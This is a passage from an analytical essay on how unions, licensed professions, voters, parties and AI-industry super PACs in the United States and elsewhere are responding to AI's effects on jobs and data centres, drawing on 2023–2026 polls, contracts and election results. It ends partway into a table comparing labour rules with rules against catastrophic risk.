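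The dockworkers' 2018 contract terms remain in force until September 2030 except where the new agreement changes them, according to the *Memorandum of Settlement* (2025) published by USMX, the employers' association. If the union and the employers cannot agree on a new technology, an arbitrator decides. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that the agreement keeps out terminals like one in Long Beach, California, where driverless trucks and cranes have replaced all human operators. But employers can still expand their use of semi-automated cranes, which a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, and two smaller ones in Virginia already have.

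Employers argue that such cranes create work. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers until it installed modern cranes, after which its volume and hours worked both nearly doubled. The employers chose this example, and some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports, where dockworkers would have lost hours. The terminal's figures alone therefore don't show whether the cranes created jobs across the coast.

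Truck drivers are much harder to organise than dockworkers because they are scattered across thousands of firms, so the Teamsters, the union that represents many of them, lobby legislators. In 2023 the California Assembly passed a Teamsters-backed bill to limit self-driving trucks without a driver present. Governor Newsom vetoed it because regulators were already working on the issue (Masiello 2023, *Missing AI Leadership on Labor Policy*).

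Bomey (2026) reports in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, still campaigns to keep driverless taxis and trucks off the streets unless they carry a safety operator. The union says this would protect the public. Companies such as Aurora reply that trucking is dangerous and that safer machines should replace human drivers. Because the argument is about road safety, better evidence that driverless trucks crash less would weaken the union's case, even if every driver still stood to lose a job.

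### Licences

A licensed occupation can keep AI out without going on strike. States reserve certain acts, such as prescribing drugs or representing someone in court, for people who have passed their exams and registered with their boards. A company that sells these services without a licensed person can face prosecution. In early 2023 Joshua Browder, whose company DoNotPay sold automated legal help, planned to have a chatbot tell a defendant in traffic court what to say through an earpiece. He cancelled the plan after state bar officials warned that he could go to jail. Existing rules against practising without a licence were enough to stop him, without a new law on AI.

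In August 2025, therapists in Illinois obtained a law that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and to record or transcribe sessions if the client consents in writing. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or produce treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the bill. Supporters argued mainly that unqualified chatbots could harm patients.

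Licensed workers have an advantage in seeking restrictions because they can argue for them on safety grounds. Therapists can ask for a rule that protects their income by pointing to a danger to patients, and the danger may well be real. A data entry clerk would have difficulty arguing that customers are safer when a person types in their addresses.

Licensing does not fully protect an occupation, though. The Illinois law is difficult to apply when someone talks about their depression with a general chatbot that nobody markets as a therapist. A state can also waive its own rules, as Utah did in January 2026 when it allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew routine prescriptions under a special state programme.

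A licence also reserves work for licence holders without fixing how many of them are employed. If AI note-writing lets each psychiatrist see 30 patients a day instead of 20, a clinic can treat the same number of patients with a third fewer psychiatrists. The work of the clinic's receptionists and typists isn't reserved at all.

Similarly, a nursing licence does not give nurses control over whether hospitals use software to calculate how many hours of care each patient needs, which affects staffing levels, or to automate patient handovers between shifts. Some hospitals have introduced both kinds of software. National Nurses United held rallies against these systems, arguing that they miss things an experienced nurse would notice. The union persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over their use but has not been able to stop hospitals from using them, according to *Labor unions nationwide are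 navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu, 2026).

### Contracts for writers and actors

Screenwriters and film actors won unusually detailed limits on generative AI through their contracts. The Writers Guild of America began a 148-day strike in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The studios had at first offered only annual meetings about new technology. The final contract lets the studios use AI alongside writers but, as Masiello summarises it, not to replace them.

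The contract does this largely through its rules on pay and credit. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original script and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without the 2023 terms, it could have a chatbot write a rough draft and then hire a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under those terms, AI-generated text does not count as written material, so the writer who turns the draft into a usable script is still its first author and receives the full $100,000. The studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot require them to use AI.

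The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in the same year. Studios agreed to get an actor's consent, and to pay the actor, before making or reusing a digital replica. They cannot count replicas of extras towards the minimum number of extras they must hire. They can still use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a person, but only after notifying the union and giving it a chance to bargain. SAG-AFTRA later also supported California's safety bill SB 1047.

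Writers and actors had several advantages that most exposed workers lack. A few large studios negotiate together, so a single contract covers much of the industry. The unions already existed, and they offer members health insurance and, for writers, control over screen credits, the kind of private benefits that Olson thought large groups need to organise. The studios still needed the strikers, because no AI system in 2023 could write a season of television or act in it.

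But the contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so a technology firm without one can release generated films without paying any of these people. Copyright law also applies to firms without union contracts. In *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a resolution of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, delegates objected to companies training AI on copyrighted work without consent or payment. Many film and music workers earn part of their pay and pension contributions from licensing such work.

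Other unions have used contracts to limit AI. Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, from a series produced partly with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, reports that unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. It recommends laws that would make bargaining easier. But only 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers outside construction belonged to a union in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Most office workers therefore have no union contract that could be used to limit AI.

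### Influence inside firms

Programmers have no licensing board and few unions, but employers have often listened to them because good ones were hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract.

That protest was about warfare. Programmers have made no comparable joint demand about their own jobs, and there are reasons to doubt they will. A campaign would divide them, as it would other exposed occupations. Their influence also depends on scarcity, so if AI lets a company manage with fewer programmers, or lets less experienced people do the same work, managers will worry less about threats to resign.

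Managers may have more power over adoption than the people they supervise. Senior executives can buy an AI system, but department heads decide whether staff use it. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested how managers respond to information about AI's effects. They showed a two-minute video to each of about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in Britain. One video summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

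Managers who watched the video on displacement became less willing to adopt AI or recommend it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which put about two-thirds of them below the control group's average. The video made them see fewer benefits and greater risks. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers were already optimistic. Before watching, more than 70 per cent had positive feelings about AI, and only 13 per cent expected it to displace labour.

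Managers who had watched the displacement video scaled back their AI plans, but they also became less inclined to hire or keep staff, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Both reductions were larger among managers who had expected to hire more people over the next year. A manager who delays AI and also freezes hiring protects current employees at best and does nothing for graduates looking for a first job.

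The experiment measured intentions minutes after a video, so the effect may fade, as the effect of political messages did in Battiston and colleagues' study. Executives could also overrule a reluctant manager. But workers have successfully hidden the benefits of a technology at least once. Merritt and colleagues cite research on football factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a cost-saving method and few factories adopted it. Resistance of this kind can slow automation without any campaign or law, but a new manager can end it quickly.

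### The unions that gain from AI

AI also creates work, and in the United States much of it has gone to members of strong unions. Data centres made up only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending, according to a June 2026 Census Bureau report cited by Bloomberg Law. But *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that they accounted for all of the growth in nonresidential construction spending that July. Without them, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier.

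The change has been dramatic for some local unions. A Boilermakers branch in southwestern Pennsylvania, whose members had seen power plants close, recruited no apprentices for four years and then assembled a class of more than 200 (Fortune, 2026). Critics say that such work ends when the building is finished. The electricians' union, the IBEW, disputes this. One of its officials told Hsu that the union has contracts that run for years and that its members will keep upgrading the equipment inside.

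AI developers have turned this shared interest into formal partnerships. In March 2026 NABTU, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced that it would work with OpenAI on apprenticeships, policy development and "project entitlement", the process of getting permission to build (NABTU, 2026). A month later the alliance announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, which it expected to employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices (NABTU, *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). Microsoft has a training partnership with the same unions.

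In September 2026 five construction unions, including the IBEW, joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data-centre operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the group plans campaigns in seven states. It offers to help officials write standards for data centres and hopes in return to prevent moratoria on building them.

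Construction unions can add political support to the money AI companies already have. They can bring local people to council meetings where a data centre is unpopular, and speak to politicians who depend on union votes. In May 2026 the IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data centres. Some construction unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose the projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

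None of this requires electricians to oppose limits on AI in hospitals or offices. The IBEW objects to restrictions on building data centres and wants strong labour standards on the sites. A rule that required a human to approve every medical decision would not reduce its members' work. Among safety regulations, requirements to test a model before release would probably not affect construction, but a long pause in training more powerful models could reduce demand for new data centres, and therefore for electricians.

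### A divided federation

The AFL-CIO has to speak for workers on both sides. Its 65 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, including nurses who regard hospital AI as a danger and pipefitters who install the cooling systems that AI needs. At its convention in June 2026, delegates easily passed a resolution on AI that demanded limits on workplace surveillance and discrimination, a duty on employers to bargain over AI, and a stronger safety net for people who lose work.

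The same resolution demands that union members build, run and maintain data centres, and that the centres' owners pay a fair share of energy and water costs. It does not call for a moratorium. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders at the convention made clear they opposed the one proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, had called the conflict between jobs and communities "a false choice".

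The resolution probably passed so easily because it contains little that any large affiliate would have to campaign against. Workplace rules don't hurt construction workers, and union labour on building sites doesn't hurt nurses. A moratorium would have protected one group of members by harming another.

Some unions wanted more than the AFL-CIO's resolution. National Nurses United formally endorsed the moratorium bill, and the American Association of University Professors announced that it had too. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short and the industry needed to slow down, although her union has not formally endorsed the bill. About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium in April, but only Nelson and the nurses' representative explicitly supported a slowdown.

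The sharpest disagreement is between electricians and office workers. In August 2026 Don Slaiman, a political coordinator for an IBEW branch near Washington, argued in the *New York Times* that anyone who enjoys streaming films or using a chatbot should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the office workers' union OPEIU, answered in the *Guardian* that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. Opponents of data centres won several local ballot votes in November, but the AFL-CIO had no common position from which to build on them.

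Turner's reasoning fits his members' interests, but a halt to construction would protect them only indirectly. Existing data centres can run models that draft letters and enter data. A moratorium might make AI scarcer and more expensive, and Sanders wants to use it to force Congress to pass safeguards, but it would not stop an insurer from buying today's software. A contract clause that prevented the insurer from replacing clerks with software would protect them more directly, if enough clerks belonged to a union to win one.

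Teachers' unions are divided as well. The American Federation of Teachers, with nearly 2 million members, is creating an AI training centre in New York City with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Truthout. Its president, Randi Weingarten, also stood beside Sanders in April, but she said the union wanted safeguards instead of a moratorium and would defer to the AFL-CIO. The professors' association that endorsed the moratorium is affiliated with her union. Teachers may see more need to influence how schools use AI than to stop it, because parents also rely on schools to look after their children during the day, which software cannot do.

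### Bargaining power after job losses

People who have lost their jobs cannot strike, but automation doesn't always weaken the workers who remain. If machines replace 400 of the invented port's 500 dockworkers and nobody else can operate the machines, a strike by the last 100 still costs $10 million a day. That is a daily loss of $100,000 per striker instead of $20,000. The dockworkers would lose this power only when the port could run without any of them. West Coast longshoremen could still close their ports eleven years after agreeing to mechanisation.

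Office work rarely has this kind of bottleneck. Suppose AI can process 80 per cent of an insurer's claims. If the clerks who handle the rest went on strike, the insurer could keep paying the easy claims and let the difficult ones wait, so its losses from the strike, already small, would shrink further. A union representing the clerks would therefore do better to negotiate early, while the insurer still needs most of the union's members.

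The screenwriters struck before AI had displaced many of them, when they could credibly point to the threat it posed and the studios still could not manage without them. Acting that early is harder for workers without a union, because creating one can take years. If AI reduces the number of clerks during that time, potential members leave, and those who remain may fear losing their jobs too.

Licences would last longer, because the law stays in place until legislators change it, and a state board can continue to prosecute unlicensed practice even if the number of practitioners falls by half. But a shrinking profession has less money from dues and fewer members to lobby for it, which would matter if AI companies asked the legislature to relax the rules. High prices and long waiting lists would give the companies a good argument.

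Workers lose their influence inside a firm when they leave it, and young people who were never hired have none. Young people also cannot use a licence to demand a job that no longer exists, and a contract that protects existing staff may even make employers slower to hire them. They and their parents can still vote.

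## Where do the public and the parties stand?

By autumn 2026 most Americans, including most Republicans, wanted more regulation of AI. Far fewer counted it among their top priorities for politicians, and legislators in most countries still mainly sought to encourage AI at work. In the November 2026 midterm elections, American voters rejected data centres in dozens of local ballots, and the AI industry failed in the close race where it spent the most. Reports explaining these votes cite electricity bills, land and public money much more often than jobs.

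### What Americans told pollsters

Four national polls asked about AI in different ways within a few weeks of one another. The AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace.

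In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it. When given four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

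The question about standards includes a drawback, slower development, so it should be more informative than a plain question about whether rules are a good idea. But people who already think AI is moving too fast wouldn't see that as a drawback. Support might have been lower if the question had included higher prices or a Chinese lead in the technology.

*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that two-thirds of people wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and reached 62 per cent even among frequent users of AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives results by party for an Economist/YouGov question about how serious the risks were.

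| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More anxious than hopeful about AI (Navigator Research) | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Republicans are much less alarmed about AI than Democrats but almost as willing to regulate it. If the polls reached similar people, at least about a third of Republicans want more rules without thinking the risks are very serious. That support could weaken if a rule proved expensive or if Republican leaders campaigned against it.

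About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a high priority, and similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed. They also gave similar answers about keeping AI under human control, but disagreed more about environmental harm and competition with other countries.

Safety ranks above jobs when people have to choose between worries. When Navigator Research asked people to pick their top two concerns from a list, 44 per cent chose safety and security, a category that covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity. The economy and society tied at 35 per cent. The economic category combined job losses with a stock-market bubble and a possible crash, so the share who had jobs in mind is probably lower.

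Neither Navigator Research's report nor AP-NORC's summary breaks the answers down by occupation. The nearest substitute is Navigator's breakdown by sex and education. Men were evenly split between anxiety and hope. Among women, 45 per cent were more anxious and 21 per cent more hopeful, and among women with a college degree the figures were 51 and 19 per cent. Women with degrees are heavily represented in exposed occupations, so fear for their jobs could explain their greater anxiety.

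Other breakdowns make that explanation less certain. Mothers were much more anxious than fathers, which suggests that some women were thinking about children and schools. Frequent users of AI are more likely to work in exposed occupations, yet 40 per cent of them were more hopeful and 26 per cent more anxious. Among people who rarely or never used AI, 11 per cent were more hopeful and 58 per cent more anxious.

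### Choosing between rules in seven countries

People can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, so researchers sometimes make them choose between policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

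The proposals varied on three features with two options each, which gives eight possible combinations. Because the survey combined the features at random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately. People chose proposals that aimed at safety roughly 56 per cent of the time and proposals that aimed at innovation roughly 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

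The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. It also held in all three settings studied (policing, warfare and the workplace). But for the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and private authority. Deployment restrictions, such as a required human sign-off, usually need government authority over workplaces, so general support for regulating AI may overstate support for them.

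Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support rose with age, education and income, but did not differ significantly by occupation or left-right position. They interpret the occupation result to mean that worry about jobs is widely shared. However, they compared occupational groups with people outside the labour force rather than comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, so they could have missed a difference between, say, programmers and plumbers.

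People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. Many of the best-paid workers exposed to AI belong to this group. If AI hurts them first, the early losers will include people who started out more sympathetic to innovation than the average voter, and their views would have to change more before they asked for strict limits.

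### How much the issue matters to voters

None of these questions measures how important people consider AI relative to other issues. Navigator Research came closer by asking people to name the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. In December 2025 only 7 per cent included AI. The share was 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, the fastest rise of any issue that year. By October AI had caught up with crime and taxes, but 61 per cent named inflation and the cost of living, 44 per cent jobs and the economy, and 41 per cent healthcare.

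The figure was much higher in an NBC exit poll, where 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). The two figures differ largely because of how the pollsters asked. Respondents in the earlier poll could name only five issues, while those in the exit poll rated each issue separately and could call all of them major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about a new substation would count. Even on this generous measure, more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #85*).

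Neither American party had become the clear choice for voters who care about AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### Why parties were slow to take it up

Battiston and colleagues had found a similar gap two years earlier in the United States, Germany and Italy. In the control group of their petition experiment, which no politician had tried to persuade, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. About two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Few knew much about the technology, and only 24 per cent could say that language models work by prediction.

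Yet parties in Europe and the United States hardly mentioned the subject in their platforms or on social media. Battiston and colleagues argue that the experiment helps explain why. Parties look for issues that mobilise their own supporters, and none of the three statements about AI, whether optimistic, balanced or pessimistic, made people more willing to sign a petition. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing beliefs. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among initially pessimistic people, and the other two raised concern about jobs mostly among initially optimistic people. Of the participants who signed a petition on the website, 52 per cent chose the balanced one, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

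Battiston and colleagues add that the mainstream parties' usual remedies don't fit the problem. Reading about AI's harms did little to increase support for redistribution, the centre-left's usual offer. Nobody knows yet who will gain or lose in the long term, so parties also cannot tell which voters to appeal to.

This explanation fits parties that favour AI better than parties that might oppose it. Only the two statements that promised to promote AI made people less willing to sign. A politician who warned about AI persuaded more people that the government should act and lost no potential activists, so on this evidence such a politician has little reason to keep quiet. More likely reasons are that voters give the issue low priority and that the parties' own supporters disagree about it. A centre-left party, for example, may depend on both construction unions that want data centres and nurses'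 unions that oppose them.

The statements also came from a fictitious politician with no party. In a real campaign, voters hear a warning about AI from someone they already like or dislike, and they may adopt or reject it for that reason. The fieldwork ended in November 2024, long before Americans began to rank AI higher among their priorities.

### What legislators say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg studied what politicians offer voters. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and searched them for terms connected with AI and automation in many languages, which found 19,411 speeches. A language model then screened each of these in its original language, without information about the speaker's party, and identified 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. Human coders checked samples, and the model agreed with the lead coder about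 whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 per cent of 538 cases. It was somewhat less accurate at classifying the speaker's proposals.

Speeches about AI and work were rare, at about 0.35 per cent of the total, but they were becoming more common. In 2023, 1.06 per cent of speeches mentioned AI or automation, and 18 per cent of those concerned work. By early 2026 the figures were 1.70 and 33.8 per cent. The share of all speeches that concerned AI and work therefore rose from about one in 520 to one in 175.

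Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2 per cent were investment and other support for adopting AI, 21.8 per cent were regulation and restriction, 20.6 per cent were training and 2.3 per cent were compensation. The regulation and restriction category covers moratoria and taxes on robots, but also limits on surveillance and a greater say for workers, so outright limits on automation must account for less than 21.8 per cent of the responses.

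The party families differed less in how often they raised the subject than in what they said about it.

| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | A threat more often than an opportunity | Evenly split between restriction and investment |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Investment |
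| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 per cent of speeches, a threat in about a third | Investment |

A speech can describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity, so the percentages can add up to more than 100.

Judging by their speeches, radical-right parties favour more automation, which is surprising because voters harmed by robots had drifted towards them. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians interpret AI through themes they already use, such as national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. These parties could change their position once enough of their own voters lose work to AI. For now, someone who supports one of them because his father lost a factory job to robots may be voting for more automation.

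After controlling for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and favour investment, while opposition parties tended to call it a threat and favour regulation. A party that promises restrictions in opposition may therefore soften its position after winning. Ministers are held responsible for economic growth, and they have often funded an AI strategy that they want to succeed.

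It is harder to explain why compensation rarely comes up in plenary speeches. Chueri and Törnberg think the people who lose out to AI may not yet form a stable group large enough to organise politics around. Young people who never got a first office job, for example, have little in common except their age, and legislators can't easily identify them to compensate them. The speeches are also only a partial record, because governments usually decide unemployment benefits in budgets and committees, where a measure can help people displaced by AI without anyone mentioning the technology.

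### Politicians who speak to office workers

In the United States, a few politicians on both sides have spoken directly to office workers whose jobs are threatened. Senator Sanders has done the most to link job losses to a restriction, through his report on 100 million jobs and his proposed moratorium on data centres. Mark Warner, a more centrist Democratic senator from Virginia, has warned of very high unemployment among recent graduates.

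On the right, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, said in 2025 that AI would destroy entry-level administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, joined Warner in November 2025 to introduce a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report lay-offs caused by AI. The bill would not restrict anything, but official figures would make it harder for companies to blame AI for lay-offs that had other causes, or to hide lay-offs that AI did cause.

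Right-wing critics of AI have had less money behind them than other groups. Gage divides American AI politics into six factions, including "MAGA Populists" on the right and "AI Populists" who campaign against the industry. She finds that only the AI Populists, the AI safety movement and the pro-industry "Tech Right" spent substantial sums in the 2026 midterms. Republican populists also have to criticise a technology that a Republican administration promotes.

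The parties in Congress differed on AI mainly over data centres. A scorecard in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rates every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI subjects. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy.

### The AI industry's money

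Companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Most of the money came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

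*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a strategy for frightening legislators that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. A group raises a very large fund, spends it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and rewards allies in both parties. A few expensive defeats can then influence hundreds of legislators who are never targeted.

The strategy's main test came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Rogelberg (2026) gives a higher total in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may have helped defeat an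 opponent without producing a friendlier member of Congress.

Primary campaigns said little about AI, even when AI companies were paying. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups spent millions on Democratic primaries in Illinois in March and often lost, but that their advertisements and leaflets only occasionally alluded to either industry. Those groups evidently did not expect praise of AI to win votes. The results are also poor evidence of public opinion on AI, since many voters would not have known that AI was at stake.

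After the primaries, the two networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge calculates that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had money available, ending June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Stan reports that the super PAC spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

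A political group can get a high win rate by spending on safe seats, so the rate is weak evidence of its influence. White (2026) shows this in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A spokesman still announced that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White finds that crypto and AI groups together also won the races they were expected to win and mostly backed losers elsewhere.

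The competitive race that drew the most money from Leading the Future was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Republicans supported by either network lost most of the closest races, including candidates backed by the side that wants more regulation. Party explains these defeats better than AI does, so the election is weak evidence of how voters see the industry. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House.

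The same problem affects the industry's opponents. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which Gage classes as populist, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. In a year like this one, a group that targeted vulnerable Republicans would have had an excellent record whatever its views on AI.

Newsweek's own calculation is open to a similar objection. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats, 13 had booster scores, and the magazine concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. But if 80 per cent of all House Republicans in close races were boosters, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if boosters were no more likely to lose than anyone else. To support its conclusion, Newsweek would need to compare the share of boosters among the losers with the share among similar Republicans who kept their seats.

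### The votes on data centres

The clearest evidence comes from ballot measures. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. One Wisconsin community voted to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

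Opposition to data centres extends beyond the places with a measure on the ballot, which were atypical because many already had a dispute over a proposed site. In a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones.

Olson's argument about group size helps explain why data centres have led to restrictions much faster than office automation has. The residents of one town, who may number only a few thousand, share the noise, the traffic and perhaps higher electricity bills. They can settle the matter with a vote that takes each of them a few minutes. A town can refuse a building, but it has no comparable way to stop an insurer's head office from replacing claims clerks with software, and the clerks may live in 20 different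 towns.

Candidates also campaigned on data centres. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Texas Democrats campaigned against the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost close to $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told her that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. The state's newly elected governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

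### Did fear for jobs move votes?

Reporters who covered the local measures attribute opposition to data centres mainly to concerns other than employment. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the grid. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought over these issues for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the economic impact of AI development, which could include jobs. Supporters of data centres talked most about employment, since construction brings work and tax revenue.

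The places with ballot measures also don't match those where office workers are threatened. Chakravorti's Wired Belt consists of the suburbs of large cities such as Atlanta and Phoenix, whereas many of the Ohio measures were in small towns. People there may still worry about AI taking jobs, and some may have voted for a ban partly to strike at an industry they distrust, but the vote totals don't show their reasons. Nearly three-quarters of Americans said in a Quinnipiac poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

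Journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the races for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both could be right if data centres served to illustrate other issues, such as living costs. Andrews's advertisements, for example, presented her opponent as more concerned with promoting the president's data centre than with reducing living costs, so a voter could agree with them without having an opinion about AI.

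To test how jobs affected the vote, researchers could compare counties with similar electricity prices, similar past voting and no proposed data centre, and check whether those with more exposed workers, or a steeper fall in junior hiring, moved further towards candidates who favoured limits on AI. A survey that followed the same people before and after they lost work would be better evidence, because graduates had other reasons to vote Democratic in 2026. The exit poll cannot isolate the effect of jobs, because it does not separate fear for jobs from anger about data centres.

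The Democrats who won made different promises. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide, because many different kinds of Democrat were elected and voters in 2028 will judge whether AI policy has improved their daily lives. A limit on data centres would be an obvious first step, since Democrats already agree on it more than Republicans do. It could satisfy a householder in Piqua within a year but would make little difference to a graduate in Atlanta looking for a first office job.

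## Would a coalition formed over jobs support rules against catastrophic risk?

People who fear losing work to AI and people who fear an AI disaster want a few of the same rules. A claims clerk wants limits on how her employer uses software, including existing software, while someone who worries about engineered pathogens wants limits on which models a company may build and release. Since 2024, the two groups have worked together most successfully to block legislation, especially attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, and have seldom won a new law together.

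### The demands, rule by rule

The table compares six rules that unions, politicians or safety advocates have proposed. The entries are judgments about how each rule would probably work.

| Rule | Effect for threatened workers | Effect on catastrophic risk | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
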